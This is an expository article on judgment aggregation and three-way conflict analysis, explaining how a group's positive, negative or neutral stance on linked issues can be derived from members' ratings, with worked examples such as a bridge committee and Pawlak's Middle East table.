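# Judgment aggregation over linked issues: deriving a group's positive, negative or neutral stance from individual ratings

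## Ratings, linked issues and three possible stances

Judgment aggregation is the task of deriving a group's answers to several questions from its members' answers. City councils, expert panels, conferences of states and courts with more than one judge all face this task. In one common form, each member rates every issue with a number, and a rule converts the numbers into a positive, negative or neutral group stance on each issue.

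Two lines of research are relevant here. Conflict analysis, which started in Polish computer science in the 1980s, supplies the table of numbers and the sorting into three classes, but it usually treats the issues as separate. Judgment aggregation theory, which grew out of legal scholarship and the mathematics of voting, studies what happens when the answer to one question limits the answers to others. It mostly works with yes-or-no answers.

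### The table of ratings

The starting point is a table with one row for each member of the group and one column for each issue. Each cell holds that member's rating of that issue. A member, called an "agent" in conflict analysis, may be a person, a party or a state. *Conflicts and Negotations* (Pawlak, 2006) gives an example with six parties to the Middle East conflict and five issues, where -1 means that a party is against, 0 that it is neutral and +1 that it is favourable. On an autonomous Palestinian state, Israel has -1, Egypt, Syria and the Palestinians have +1, and Jordan and Saudi Arabia have 0. Pawlak lets the entries stand for opinions, beliefs, views or votes, although a belief is not the same as a vote.

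Most researchers in this tradition compare the table's rows to find out which agents side with each other. The group's stance on an issue comes from the issue's column instead. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) remark in *Three-Way Conflict Analysis Based on Alliance and Conflict Functions* that researchers seldom describe this second use explicitly, because the formulas stay the same when agents and issues are swapped. The usual rule averages the column and compares the average with two thresholds, a high one for a positive stance and a low one for a negative stance, with neutral in between.

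A small example will serve throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* opens with a city council that has to decide about a bridge and asks its members for their reasons as well as their votes. Suppose that the bridge already stands, and that a committee of seven rates three statements about it:

- A: the bridge is unsafe.
- B: money for the repair is available.
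- C: the city should repair it this year.

| Members | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Two members | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| Two members | -1 | +1 | -1 |

Here +1 means that the member accepts the statement and -1 that the member rejects it. "For" and "against" would be misleading labels, because rating A at +1 does not mean being in favour of unsafe bridges.

### What a zero may mean

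No member of this committee has given a rating of 0. Suppose an eighth member joins and rates A at 0. She may have read the engineers' report and found the evidence evenly balanced, or she may not have read it. She may think the bridge is safe for cars but unsafe for lorries, she may not care, or she may be abstaining because her brother owns the repair firm. Her rating would be the same in each case.

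Attitude measurement has traditionally read a middle rating as indifference. Thurstone, in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), places a "neutral zone" of indifferent attitudes between the two ends of the scale. Later survey research gives good grounds to doubt that most people who choose the middle are indifferent. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, followed up people who chose a "neither/nor" answer and found that the vast majority of these answers were "face-saving don't knows". They surveyed 3,113 people in Britain in the spring of 2008. Each person got one question, on the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, and anyone who picked the middle then had to say whether they held an opinion "right in the middle" or had none. The paper notes that the wording partly explains the result, since someone with no opinion on a statement can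 truthfully say that they neither agree nor disagree with it. The topics matter too, because the researchers picked ones on which they expected many people to have no view. The answer card also did not list "don't know". In a committee that has studied its agenda, fewer zeros would presumably reflect ignorance.

Someone with mixed feelings may hold strong views in both directions. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, asked 45 people, nearly all students, to rate robots and staplers on a nine-point scale from negative to positive. The averages were almost the same, at 5.89 for robots and 5.80 for staplers, but on separate questions about conflicting thoughts, indecision and mixed feelings, robots averaged 5.70 and staplers 2.99. The experiment shows that two nearly identical ratings near the middle can reflect very different states of mind, although one pair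 of words and a small student sample can't establish how common such hidden conflict is. Similarly, Schneider and colleagues had earlier found wide differences in ambivalence among 29 pictures that people had all rated as neutral.

A neutral rating can also mean "it depends". Toomela (2025), in *If Gordon Allport was right*, lists this among the things that "neutral" can convey in a personality questionnaire, along with "I have no idea" and "I do not understand the statement". *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* reports that patients testing a German questionnaire about hospital care had the same difficulty with its midpoint, which was labelled "undecided". One patient objected that he had a clear opinion, which was that the statement held for some of the staff and not for others. The translators changed the label to "partly", and the problem disappeared in the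 next round.

Some of this confusion is easy to prevent. In *Developing the Inpatient Mental Health Pharmaceutical Assessment and Care Tool (IMPACT)*, a panel of experts rated risk indicators on a seven-point scale, with a separate "outside my expertise" answer so that "neutral" would not have several meanings. If an existing table of ratings contains only numbers, no rule can recover which meaning a neutral rating had.

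Conflict analysts also disagree about what 0 means. Pawlak treats two agents who are both neutral on an issue as neutral towards each other, while Yiyu Yao, who reworked the model in 2019, treats them as allied because they hold the same view. Luo and colleagues show that this choice can change the result. In their example, two agents are both neutral on four issues out of five and take opposite sides on the fifth. Scoring an alliance as +1, neutrality as 0 and a conflict as -1, then averaging over the five issues, gives -1/5 under Pawlak's reading and +3/5 under Yao's. With thresholds at -1/2 and +1/2, the agents are neutral towards each other under Pawlak's reading but allies under Yao's, although they disagree on the only issue on which either takes a side.

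Judgment aggregation theory represents a member by the set of statements that the member accepts, so rejecting A means accepting "not A". Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, accordingly distinguishes "judging that not" from "not judging that". A rating of -1 on A adds "not A" to the set, while a rating of 0 adds neither A nor "not A". This translation suits a member who has no opinion or finds the evidence balanced, but not the patient who used 0 to mean "partly".

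### What a graded rating may mean

Pawlak's cells hold only -1, 0 and +1. Yao's version allows any number from -1 to +1. This finer scale creates a second ambiguity. For example, a member might rate B, the statement about the money, at +0.5.

The number may give the strength of a preference, as on ordinary survey scales, which record the direction and intensity of an attitude in one answer. It may also be a probability. If -1 stands for "certainly false" and +1 for "certainly true", then +0.5 corresponds to a probability of 3/4 that the money is there. Or it may be a degree of truth, for example when the member knows for certain that three quarters of the sum is in the account. Fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1, uses degrees of this kind, and Luo and colleagues liken the two thresholds of conflict analysis to the cut-offs that turn such degrees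 into three levels.

These interpretations of a rating have different consequences when one issue depends on others. Suppose a member rates both A and B at +0.5, and C holds exactly when A and B both hold. If the ratings represent probabilities of 3/4 each, the probability of C can be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4, depending on how A and B are correlated, so any rating of C from 0 to +0.5 is consistent. If they are degrees of truth, and "and" takes the lower of the two degrees, as is usual in fuzzy logic, C must be rated exactly +0.5. If they are strengths of preference, the ratings of A and B barely constrain the rating of C, since a member may be only mildly in favor of A and B and still strongly want C.

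Judgment aggregation theory mostly avoids the question because it doesn't use grades. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) notes that accepting a statement could mean desiring it to be true, but uses the standard reading, that it means believing it to be true. A separate theory of how to combine probabilities has existed since the 1960s. Mongin observes that, with a few exceptions, researchers have developed each theory without knowing about the other.

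### Linked issues

For the bridge committee, C holds exactly when A and B both hold, meaning the city should repair the bridge this year if and only if it is unsafe and the money is available. All seven members accept this link, and none violates it.

Issues are linked when some combinations of answers to them are inconsistent. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations, but the link in the bridge example permits only four: yes to all three, yes only to "the bridge is unsafe", yes only to "money is available", and no to all three. It rules out, for instance, the combination of an unsafe bridge, available money and no repair.

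A set of answers is *consistent* if all of them can be right together. "The bridge is unsafe, and the city should not repair it this year" is consistent, because the money may be lacking. A set is *complete* if it has an answer on every issue. This example is incomplete because it has no answer on B. A set is *deductively closed* if it contains every answer on the listed issues that follows from the answers already in it. The example is not deductively closed either, because accepting A and rejecting C implies rejecting B, given the link. Adding "no money" makes the set both closed and complete.

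A set of accepted answers can be closed without being complete, which matters for a scheme that allows neutral stances. If a group accepts A and is neutral on B and C, its set is incomplete but closed, because the danger of the bridge alone implies nothing about money or repairs. If the group also accepts B but stays neutral on C, it has not contradicted itself, but its set is not closed, because C follows from A and B. A complete and consistent set is always closed. Completeness means it must contain either an answer or its opposite, and if the answer follows from the set, including the opposite would make the set inconsistent.

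The last definition concerns clashes. A *minimal inconsistent set* is a set of answers that cannot all be right, but that becomes consistent when any one of them is taken away. Every issue has a trivial one, the statement together with its own denial. The bridge example has three more:

- accepting C and rejecting A;
- accepting C and rejecting B;
- accepting A, accepting B and rejecting C.

Removing any one answer from the last of these sets leaves two answers that are consistent with each other. The set has three answers, and no minimal inconsistent set in the example has more. The letter z denotes the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set, so z is 3 here. For issues without any links, z is 2.

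This count treats the link as fixed background that nobody votes on, as List does in the corresponding legal example. The members can also judge the link as a fourth statement. The clash then involves four answers instead of three.

### The discursive dilemma

When the committee votes, five of the seven members accept A (the three in the first row and the two in the second), five accept B, and three accept C while four reject it. The majority therefore holds that the bridge is unsafe, that the money is available and that the city should not repair the bridge this year. These judgments are the minimal inconsistent set of three, and no member holds all of them.

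Averaging the ratings gives the same result. A has five ratings of +1 and two of -1, so its sum is 3 and its average is 3/7. B has the same average. C has three ratings of +1 and four of -1, so its average is -1/7. The averages for A and B are positive and the average for C is negative, which is the pattern that the link forbids.

This is the *discursive dilemma*, in which every member is consistent but the majority is not. List states that it can occur when the issues have a minimal inconsistent set of three or more answers. Two answers are not enough because any two majorities in the same group share at least one member, who accepts both answers, so the two answers cannot be inconsistent if the members are consistent. Three majorities need not have a member in common. In the committee, the majorities for A and for B share the three members of the first row, and the majority against C consists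 of the other four.

The problem can also arise without a special rule about bridges. In List's example, a government judges whether it can afford a budget deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can afford one, and whether it should spend more on health care. The ordinary meaning of "if" links these three statements, yet majorities can accept the first two and reject the third.

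A committee might try to avoid the problem by voting on fewer issues. The city repairs the bridge if the committee votes only on A and B and lets C follow, but not if it votes only on C. Legal theorists encountered the problem in this form, with two reasonable procedures giving opposite results, and named it the doctrinal paradox. Their standard case has three judges and a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if the contract forbade a certain act and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both conditions, and the other two each accept a different one. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects liability.

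Mongin insists on distinguishing the paradox from the dilemma. The paradox is a conflict between two methods, each with a serious argument for it. Voting on the conclusion respects the verdict each member reached, while voting on the reasons gives the group a decision it can justify. The dilemma is a contradiction within one set of answers, and it does not require anyone to say which issues are the reasons and which the conclusion. The dilemma is the more natural description for a table of ratings, since the table does not mark C as the conclusion.

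### Where the two fields come from

Pawlak proposed his model of conflict in 1984. His lecture abstract *Conflict Analysis* traces it to rough set theory, his method for describing a set when the available information does not settle exactly what belongs to it. The model starts from relations of alliance, conflict and neutrality between agents. These obey rules that Pawlak likens to proverbs, such as "enemy of my enemy is my friend". The rules are consistency conditions of a sort, but they constrain how agents relate to one another, not which answers on different issues can be right together. Pawlak does compare issues in one respect, by asking which of them one could drop and still tell the agents apart. In the Middle East table, three of the five are enough. But this result reflects the pattern of the ratings, and two issues could have identical columns without being logically linked. Yao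 later joined the model to what he calls three-way decision, a general approach to dividing things into three classes.

The other field has older roots. Condorcet found in 1785 that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Mongin points out that Condorcet called the propositions chosen by the majority an "inconsistent system", which makes the fault one of logic as well as preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921 as early observers of similar problems, and the French mathematician Guilbaud extended Condorcet's idea from preferences to opinions in general in 1952. The field itself began with the work of the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who studied how courts with several judges reach decisions. Most accounts date the doctrinal paradox to their 1986 article, but Mongin denies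 that it appears there and places it in papers of 1992 and 1993.

In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem affects not only courts but any group that must take a common view on several connected questions, and he named it the "discursive dilemma". A year later Christian List and Pettit published the first formal model and proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Their result was the first in a series of general impossibility theorems. Their model requires the group to answer yes or no on every issue. Conflict analysis also allows a neutral stance, so an average as close to zero as the committee's -1/7 on C may well count as neutral, depending on where the lower threshold is set.

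## Averaging the ratings on one issue and applying two thresholds

The standard rule of conflict analysis has three steps for each issue:

1. Add up the members' ratings of the issue.
2. Divide the sum by the number of members, which gives an average between -1 and +1.
3. Compare the average with l and h. The stance is positive if the average is h or more, negative if it is l or less, and neutral if it lies strictly between them.

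Luo and colleagues credit the averaging and the thresholds to Yao's *Three-way conflict analysis* (2019). Yao averaged along the rows of the table to find each agent's overall attitude to a set of issues. Luo and colleagues also average down the columns to find the group's attitude to each issue. They require l to be below zero and h above it, with neither beyond the ends of the scale. An average of 0 is therefore always neutral, and a unanimous +1 is always positive.

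With thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3, the bridge committee is positive on A and B, which both average 3/7, and neutral on C (the repair), which averages -1/7. These stances are consistent but not deductively closed.

### Six members and five issues

Luo and colleagues illustrate the rule with six members, whom they leave unnamed, and five issues.

| Member | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
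|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| 6 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stance, h = 1/3** | positive | positive | positive | neutral | neutral |
| **Stance, h = 0.34** | neutral | positive | neutral | neutral | neutral |

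They set the thresholds at -1/3 and +1/3, which makes three issues positive and two neutral. Issues 1 and 3 are positive only because an average equal to h counts as reaching it. If h rises to 0.34, both become neutral, so someone who rounds 1/3 to 0.34 instead of 0.33 in a spreadsheet gets one positive issue instead of three. Raising h further, up to 1/2, changes nothing, because six ratings of -1, 0 or +1 always average to a multiple of 1/6. In a small group, most changes to a threshold therefore have no effect, but a few tiny ones change several stances at once.

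No issue in this table has a negative stance, but two do in Pawlak's Middle East table, which Lang (2019) reprints in full in *Three-Way Decisions-Based Conflict Analysis Models*. With the same thresholds, the group of six parties is for an autonomous Palestinian state, which has an average rating of 1/3. It is against Israel keeping East Jerusalem and against Israeli outposts on the Golan Heights, which both average -1/3. It is neutral on Israeli outposts along the Jordan and on citizenship for Palestinians living in Arab countries, which both average -1/6. These stances describe the balance of opinion among six parties that count equally, so all six would not necessarily accept them as a settlement.

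### A majority by a fixed margin

When every rating is -1, 0 or +1, the sum of the ratings is the number of supporters minus the number of opponents, where a supporter is a member who rates the issue +1 and an opponent one who rates it -1. The average therefore reaches h exactly when

supporters - opponents ≥ h × (number of members).

A negative stance likewise needs the opponents to lead by at least -l times the number of members. With h = 1/3, a positive stance needs a lead of at least two in a group of six, three in a group of seven and 34 in a group of 100. If nobody is neutral, a lead of one third of the group means that two thirds of the members are supporters, so h = 1/3 requires a two-thirds majority. Similarly, h = 1/2 requires a three-quarters majority.

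Voting theorists call this rule a majority based on difference of votes. García-Lapresta and Llamazares (2001) were the first to analyse it, in *Majority decisions based on difference of votes*, although two earlier authors had mentioned it in passing. In their version, one side wins if it leads by more than k votes, and otherwise the result is a tie. Setting k to 0 gives simple majority, and setting it to one less than the number of voters gives unanimity. The bridge committee needs a lead of at least three, so its k is 2.

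Llamazares (2005), in *The forgotten decision rules*, uses an example with 101 voters to argue for requiring a margin of victory. Under simple majority, one vote to none is a win, even though 100 people are indifferent. An absolute majority, which requires more than half of all voters, prevents this, but it makes 51 votes to 50 a win and 50 to none not a win, which Llamazares calls paradoxical. With a margin k of 25, a side must lead by more than 25 votes, so it needs 26 votes if nobody opposes it and 27 if one person does.

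A margin also protects a result against changes of mind. With k at 25, at least 26 voters must change their votes to turn a win for one side into a win for the other, because the sum of the votes has to fall from at least +26 to at most -26 and each person who switches sides lowers it by only two. In the bridge committee, five members accept A and two reject it. If two of the five switched sides, the stance would become neutral, and if three did, it would become negative. Llamazares proves that whenever another rule with the same protection picks a winner, the difference-of-votes rule picks the same one, provided that the other rule treats voters and sides equally and never lets extra support hurt a side. A single voter can still tip the result between a win and a tie, but Llamazares shows that this is true of every rule whose result is not always the same.

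With finer ratings, the average can favour one option while most people prefer the other. García-Lapresta and Llamazares, in *Preference intensities and majority decisions based on difference of support between alternatives*, consider five people, three of whom prefer one option and two the other. On the scale from -1 to +1, one version of their example has ratings of +0.6, +0.2, +0.4, -0.8 and -1. The average is -0.12, although most of the ratings are positive. Whether this is a merit depends on whether the numbers mean the same thing for different people, since one member's -1 may express no stronger a feeling than another's -0.5. Members can also exaggerate. If the one at +0.2 claims +1 instead, the average rises to +0.04. García-Lapresta and Llamazares acknowledge this weakness, but still think it better to let people express degrees than to force them to the extremes.

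For graded ratings, the same paper shows that requiring one side's total support to lead the other's by k is equivalent to averaging the ratings and applying two symmetric thresholds. On the scale used here, h is k divided by the number of members, and l is -h. The same rule therefore appears in both voting theory and conflict analysis, under different names.

### What the rule guarantees

The average-and-threshold rule treats members equally, because swapping two rows of the table leaves every average unchanged. It is also monotonic, meaning that a member who raises a rating never makes the group's stance less favourable.

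If l = -h, the rule also treats the two sides equally, so reversing the sign of every rating reverses the stance. Voting theorists call this property "neutrality", which is unrelated to a neutral stance. It matters when a statement can be worded in two opposite ways. Suppose the bridge committee sets l at -0.2 and h at +0.5. The average on "the bridge is unsafe" is 3/7, or about 0.43, so the stance is neutral. If the statement had been "the bridge is safe", the average would have been -0.43 and the stance negative. The committee would reject the claim that the bridge is safe but take no side on whether it is unsafe. Unequal thresholds can still be reasonable, such as when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, but someone then has to decide which wording goes on the ballot.

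Llamazares proves that, for ratings of -1, 0 and +1, only the difference-of-votes rules have these three properties and two more. One is that when all members give the same rating, the group adopts it. The other is cancellation, which means that replacing a +1 and a -1 with two zeros doesn't change the result. King and Powers (2018), in *Beyond neutrality*, extend the result to unequal thresholds. They show that only the rules with a separate required lead for each side satisfy equal treatment of members, monotonicity and cancellation.

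In *A new characterization of absolute qualified majority voting*, Houy (2007) replaces cancellation with the condition that an opponent can improve a side's result by abstaining exactly when an abstainer could improve it by voting for that side. Suppose that four members of a seven-member committee support a statement, two oppose it and one is neutral. The lead is two, one short of the three that a threshold of 1/3 requires. The stance becomes positive if an opponent moves to 0 or if the neutral member moves to +1. Under a rule that requires five supporters, only the second move would help. Houy cites the European Council as a body that uses such fixed numbers, and interprets the contrast as equal versus unequal treatment of those who vote and those who abstain.

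### May's theorem and the exact tie

The best-known result about majority voting already has three possible ratings and three possible results. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, showed that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. As Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets them out, they are:

- The rule gives exactly one result for every combination of ratings.
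- It treats members equally.
- It treats the two sides equally.
- It is *positively responsive*: if the result is neutral or positive and one member raises a rating while nobody else changes, the new result is positive.

The proof starts with a tie. Reversing every rating in a tie doesn't change the numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral members, so a rule that treats members equally must give the same result. A rule that treats the two sides equally must give the opposite result. Only a neutral result is its own opposite, so a rule that meets both conditions must make every tie neutral.

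Now suppose supporters lead by one. If one of them moved to 0, the sides would tie and the result would be neutral. By positive responsiveness, moving that member back to +1 must make the result positive. Repeating this step shows that the result is also positive for every larger lead. Because the rule treats both sides equally, the result is negative whenever opponents lead, so it is neutral only at an exact tie.

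A wider neutral zone therefore violates one of the four conditions, and with symmetric thresholds that condition is positive responsiveness. On C, three members of the bridge committee are in favour and four against, which gives a neutral stance with thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3. If one opponent moves to 0, the committee is tied at three each and its stance is still neutral, but positive responsiveness requires it to become positive. The threshold rule satisfies all four conditions only when both thresholds are close enough to zero that a lead of one decides the stance. In the committee of seven, this means that neither threshold can be further from zero than 1/7.

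Many rules with a neutral zone satisfy the other conditions. Hansen's example is unanimity, the threshold rule with l at -1 and h at +1. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* mentions a two-thirds rule under which society counts as indifferent unless at least two thirds of voters prefer the same option.

Whether losing positive responsiveness is a defect depends on what a neutral result means. The condition makes sense if "neutral" means an exact tie that the slightest extra support for either side should break, as in an election that must have a winner. A committee that wants "neutral" to mean "too divided to take a side" has no reason to accept the condition, because one member's change of mind does not unite a divided group.

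May's theorem also concerns one question at a time. May thought that choices among more than two options would reduce to choices between pairs. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's reply that this holds only if the pairwise choices are transitive, meaning that a group that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The three comparisons are then linked issues, and a margin does not make them fit together. García-Lapresta and Llamazares give an example with 20 people:

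- Five people rank x first, y second and z third.
- Six rank y first, z second and x third.
- Nine rank z first, x second and y third.

The group prefers x to y by 14 to 6, y to z by 11 to 9, and z to x by 15 to 5. As averages, these leads are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

| Upper threshold h (with l = -h) | Group preferences |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | x over y, y over z, z over x |
| above 0.1, up to 0.4 | x over y, z over x |
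| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | z over x |
| above 0.5 | none |

The lowest thresholds produce a cycle. A slightly higher threshold removes it, but the group then prefers z to x and x to y without preferring z to y. The bridge committee has the same problem when it accepts A and B but stays neutral on C. García-Lapresta and Llamazares limit their theorems to two options, partly to avoid such inconsistencies.

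### How neutral ratings dilute the average

A neutral rating adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the number of members, so it pulls the average towards zero. It can turn a positive or negative stance into a neutral one, but never a positive stance into a negative one.

Suppose people who know nothing about the bridge join the committee and rate every statement 0. If two join, the average on A falls from 3/7 to 3/9, which just reaches the threshold of 1/3. If a third joins, the average falls to 3/10, and the committee no longer holds that the bridge is unsafe, even though five of the seven members with a view still accept A.

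The alternative is to divide by the number of members who take a side:

(supporters - opponents) / (supporters + opponents).

Additional neutral members then make no difference, and A stays at 3/7. In the table from Luo and colleagues, this changes how the issues compare:

| Issue | Supporters | Opponents | Neutral | Average over all | Average over those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
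| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Issues 1 and 3 have the same average over all members, but among those who take a side, supporters outnumber opponents two to one on issue 1 and three to one on issue 3. If h is 0.4, the ordinary rule gives a neutral stance on both issues, while the alternative gives a positive stance on issue 3.

Llamazares points out that the second method is equivalent to requiring a fixed ratio of supporters to opponents. A threshold of 1/3 corresponds to a ratio of two to one, however many people are neutral. The method's weakness is that a few people can decide for everyone. With one supporter, no opponents and 100 neutral members, it gives an average of 1, the highest possible, while the ordinary average is below 0.01.

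Legislatures similarly differ on whether members who don't vote count toward the total. Vermeule notes in *Absolute Voting Rules* that the US Congress needs a majority of those present and voting to pass a law, while the legislatures of California and Minnesota need a majority of all elected members. In a chamber of 100, a bill with 45 votes for and 40 against would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The second rule hurts a bill more than dilution does, because failing to vote has the same effect as voting against it. In an average, a supporter who moves from +1 to 0 lowers the average half as much as one who moves from +1 to -1.

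Judgment aggregation theorists have also had to choose what to count when setting thresholds. *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (2017) defines its acceptance and rejection quotas as shares of the people who do not abstain. According to a footnote, quotas could also be fixed numbers of votes, and real voting rules often combine the two by requiring both enough participation and a large enough share of participants. *Majority decisions based on difference of votes* studies a related compromise, in which the winner needs a minimum number of votes as well as a lead. Terzopoulou's *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments* works out several kinds of threshold for members who judge only some of the issues, including some that depend on the number of abstentions and others that apply to the margin between the two sides.

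The better choice depends on what the zeros mean. A member who finds the evidence evenly balanced has a view about the bridge, and that view can reasonably pull the group towards neutral, but a member who has not read the engineers' report gives the group no reason to doubt the others' judgment. If the table records both as 0, the group has to treat them alike.

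## Alternatives to the average: separate counts and medians

On issues 4 and 5 of the table with six members and five issues, two members are for, two are against and two are neutral. The average rating is 0, the same as if all six members were neutral, because each +1 cancels a -1. Luo and colleagues' main objection to averaging is that it doesn't distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one.

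The problem also arises in larger tables. In the same paper's case study, 14 cities in the Chinese province of Gansu rate 11 development issues, such as roads, factories and mineral resources. On the ecological environment, six cities are for, six are against and two are neutral, which again gives an average of 0. With thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3, the cities as a group are against building entertainment facilities and neutral on the other ten issues. All ten neutral stances come from disagreement rather than a general lack of interest, since at least nine cities take a side on each issue, with at least three for and three against.

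Moving the thresholds does not meet Luo and colleagues' objection, because every rule that compares an average with thresholds has the property they object to, which voting theorists call cancellation. A group that wants to tell division from indifference therefore needs a different kind of rule. The distinction matters when the group must decide what to do after a neutral result, since a divided committee may have to negotiate while an indifferent one can drop the issue. The average is enough if the group only wants to know which side is stronger and by how much.

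### Support and opposition as two numbers

The remedy is to keep two numbers for each issue, the support share (the fraction of all members who rate it +1) and the opposition share (the fraction who rate it -1). The average is the support share minus the opposition share, so an average of 1/3 can come from support and opposition shares of 2/3 and 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/3 and 0.

Luo and colleagues derive these shares indirectly. They imagine one agent who supports everything and another who opposes everything, and measure how far the group agrees and conflicts with each. This gives four pairs of measures, but all four reduce to the same two shares. The dispute between Pawlak and Yao over whether two neutral agents are allies makes no difference, because neither imaginary agent is neutral.

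Lang had already put the idea in a general form, in which the group asks whether each issue has enough support to be accepted and, separately, whether it has enough opposition to be rejected. The two yes-or-no answers give four possible cases.

| | Too little opposition to reject | Enough opposition to reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough support to accept** | positive | neutral (divided) |
| **Too little support to accept** | neutral (indifferent) | negative |

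Lang calls two different neutral cases "non-commitment", one where the group has grounds both for accepting the issue and for rejecting it, and one where it has grounds for neither. A member's zero may mean indifference, but it may also mean that the member has not read the report.

The general form does not fix how to measure support. Shares are one option, which Lang takes from a model by Fan, Qi and Wei. In that model, support is sufficient if its share exceeds one cut-off, and opposition is sufficient if its share exceeds another. The divided case can occur only if the two cut-offs are low enough. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so if each side needs more than half of the members, support and opposition can't both be sufficient. Every neutral stance then falls into the "indifferent" cell, however strongly the members disagree.

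### The six members again

Suppose that support of at least 1/2 is enough to accept an issue, and that opposition above 1/4 is enough to reject it.

| Issue | For | Against | Neutral | Average | Support share | Opposition share | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | neutral (divided) |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | positive |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | positive |
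| 4 and 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | negative |

Issues 1 and 3 have the same average, so no pair of thresholds on the average can separate them. Here issue 3 is positive, while issue 1 is neutral because a third of the group opposes it. Replacing one +1 and one -1 on issue 1 with two zeros gives the counts of issue 3.

The result for issues 4 and 5 is harder to defend. Supporters and opponents are equal in number, yet the stance is negative because the threshold for opposition is lower than the threshold for support. That may suit a group in which any sizeable minority should be able to block a proposal, but blocking a proposal is not the same as being against it. The same rule would also give the group a negative stance on the opposite proposal.

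One solution is to use the same cut-off for both sides. If a share of 1/3 is enough for either, issues 1, 4 and 5 become neutral and divided, while issues 2 and 3 stay positive. The other solution, from Luo and colleagues, is to set a high and a low threshold for each share. A positive stance requires high support and low opposition, a negative stance requires the reverse, and everything else is neutral. With 1/4 as the low threshold and 1/2 as the high one, issues 4 and 5 are neutral, since a share of 1/3 is neither high nor low. Each share can be low, middling or high, so of the nine possible combinations, one is positive, one is negative and seven are neutral.

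This version can give a negative stance where the average gives a neutral one, so it is not simply stricter. In the Gansu table, three cities are for building roads, seven are against and four are neutral. The average is -2/7, which is neutral with thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3. But the opposition share is 1/2 and the support share is only 3/14, so the stance under the four thresholds is negative. Mineral resources have the same ratings and therefore the same result. On the ecological environment, where the cities split six to six, the stance remains neutral.

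### What separate counts cost

The first disadvantage is having more thresholds to set. The average needs two, while Luo and colleagues' version needs four, and someone has to defend each of them to the members whose issue just missed it.

The group also loses its single ranking of issues. Averages put all issues in one order, which is useful to a council that can afford only two projects out of five. Separate shares of support and opposition do not always give an order. Issue 2 does better than issue 3 because it has more support and less opposition. Issue 1, however, has both more support and more opposition than issue 3, so the shares alone do not determine which of those two the group favours more. To rank them, the group would have to decide how much support makes up for a given amount of opposition. If it gives support and opposition equal weight, it gets the same ranking as the average.

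Separate counts of support and opposition add information to the average only when some members are neutral. Nobody on the bridge committee gives a neutral rating, so its two shares always add up to 1 and can both be calculated from the average. Requiring support of at least 1/2 and opposition of at most 1/3 is then the same as requiring an average of at least 1/3.

With graded ratings, it is also unclear whether a member at +0.1 counts as a supporter. Luo and colleagues restrict their method to ratings of -1, 0 and +1 and leave finer scales to later work. One could average the positive and the negative ratings separately, but ten members at +0.1 would then provide as much support as one member at +1.

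### The median and the majority grade

Another alternative to the average is the median, the middle rating when all the ratings are ordered from lowest to highest. The best-known median-based method in voting theory is majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki introduced in 2007. Voters grade each candidate separately, using words such as "Great", "Good", "Average", "Poor" and "Terrible", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins.

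Balinski and Laraki call this median the majority grade, defined as the highest grade for which an absolute majority of voters give that grade or a better one. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) gives an example with five numerical grades: 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The majority grade is 6, because three of the five voters give at least 6 and only two give at least 7. If two candidates tie, the method removes the majority grade once from each candidate's list and compares the majority grades of the remaining lists. Repeating this in the example produces the sequence 6, 5, 7, 2, 9. The same paper reports surveys from two American presidential elections in which Donald Trump's majority grade was "Poor" both times, while Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden each received "Average".

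Grades in words have an order but no fixed distances between them. That is enough for a median, but an average needs numbers. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) adds the more political argument that a majority would reject any grade above the median and at least half of the voters would object to any grade below it. In the example, three of five voters find 7 too high and three find 5 too low. The paper also notes that the method was first used to grade wines, where each bottle gets a label and there is no need to choose a winner. Similarly, a group that rates issues wants a stance on each one and need not pick the best.

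When every rating is -1, 0 or +1, the median is equivalent to the absolute majority rule. The result is +1 if more than half of the members rate the issue +1, -1 if more than half rate it -1, and 0 otherwise.

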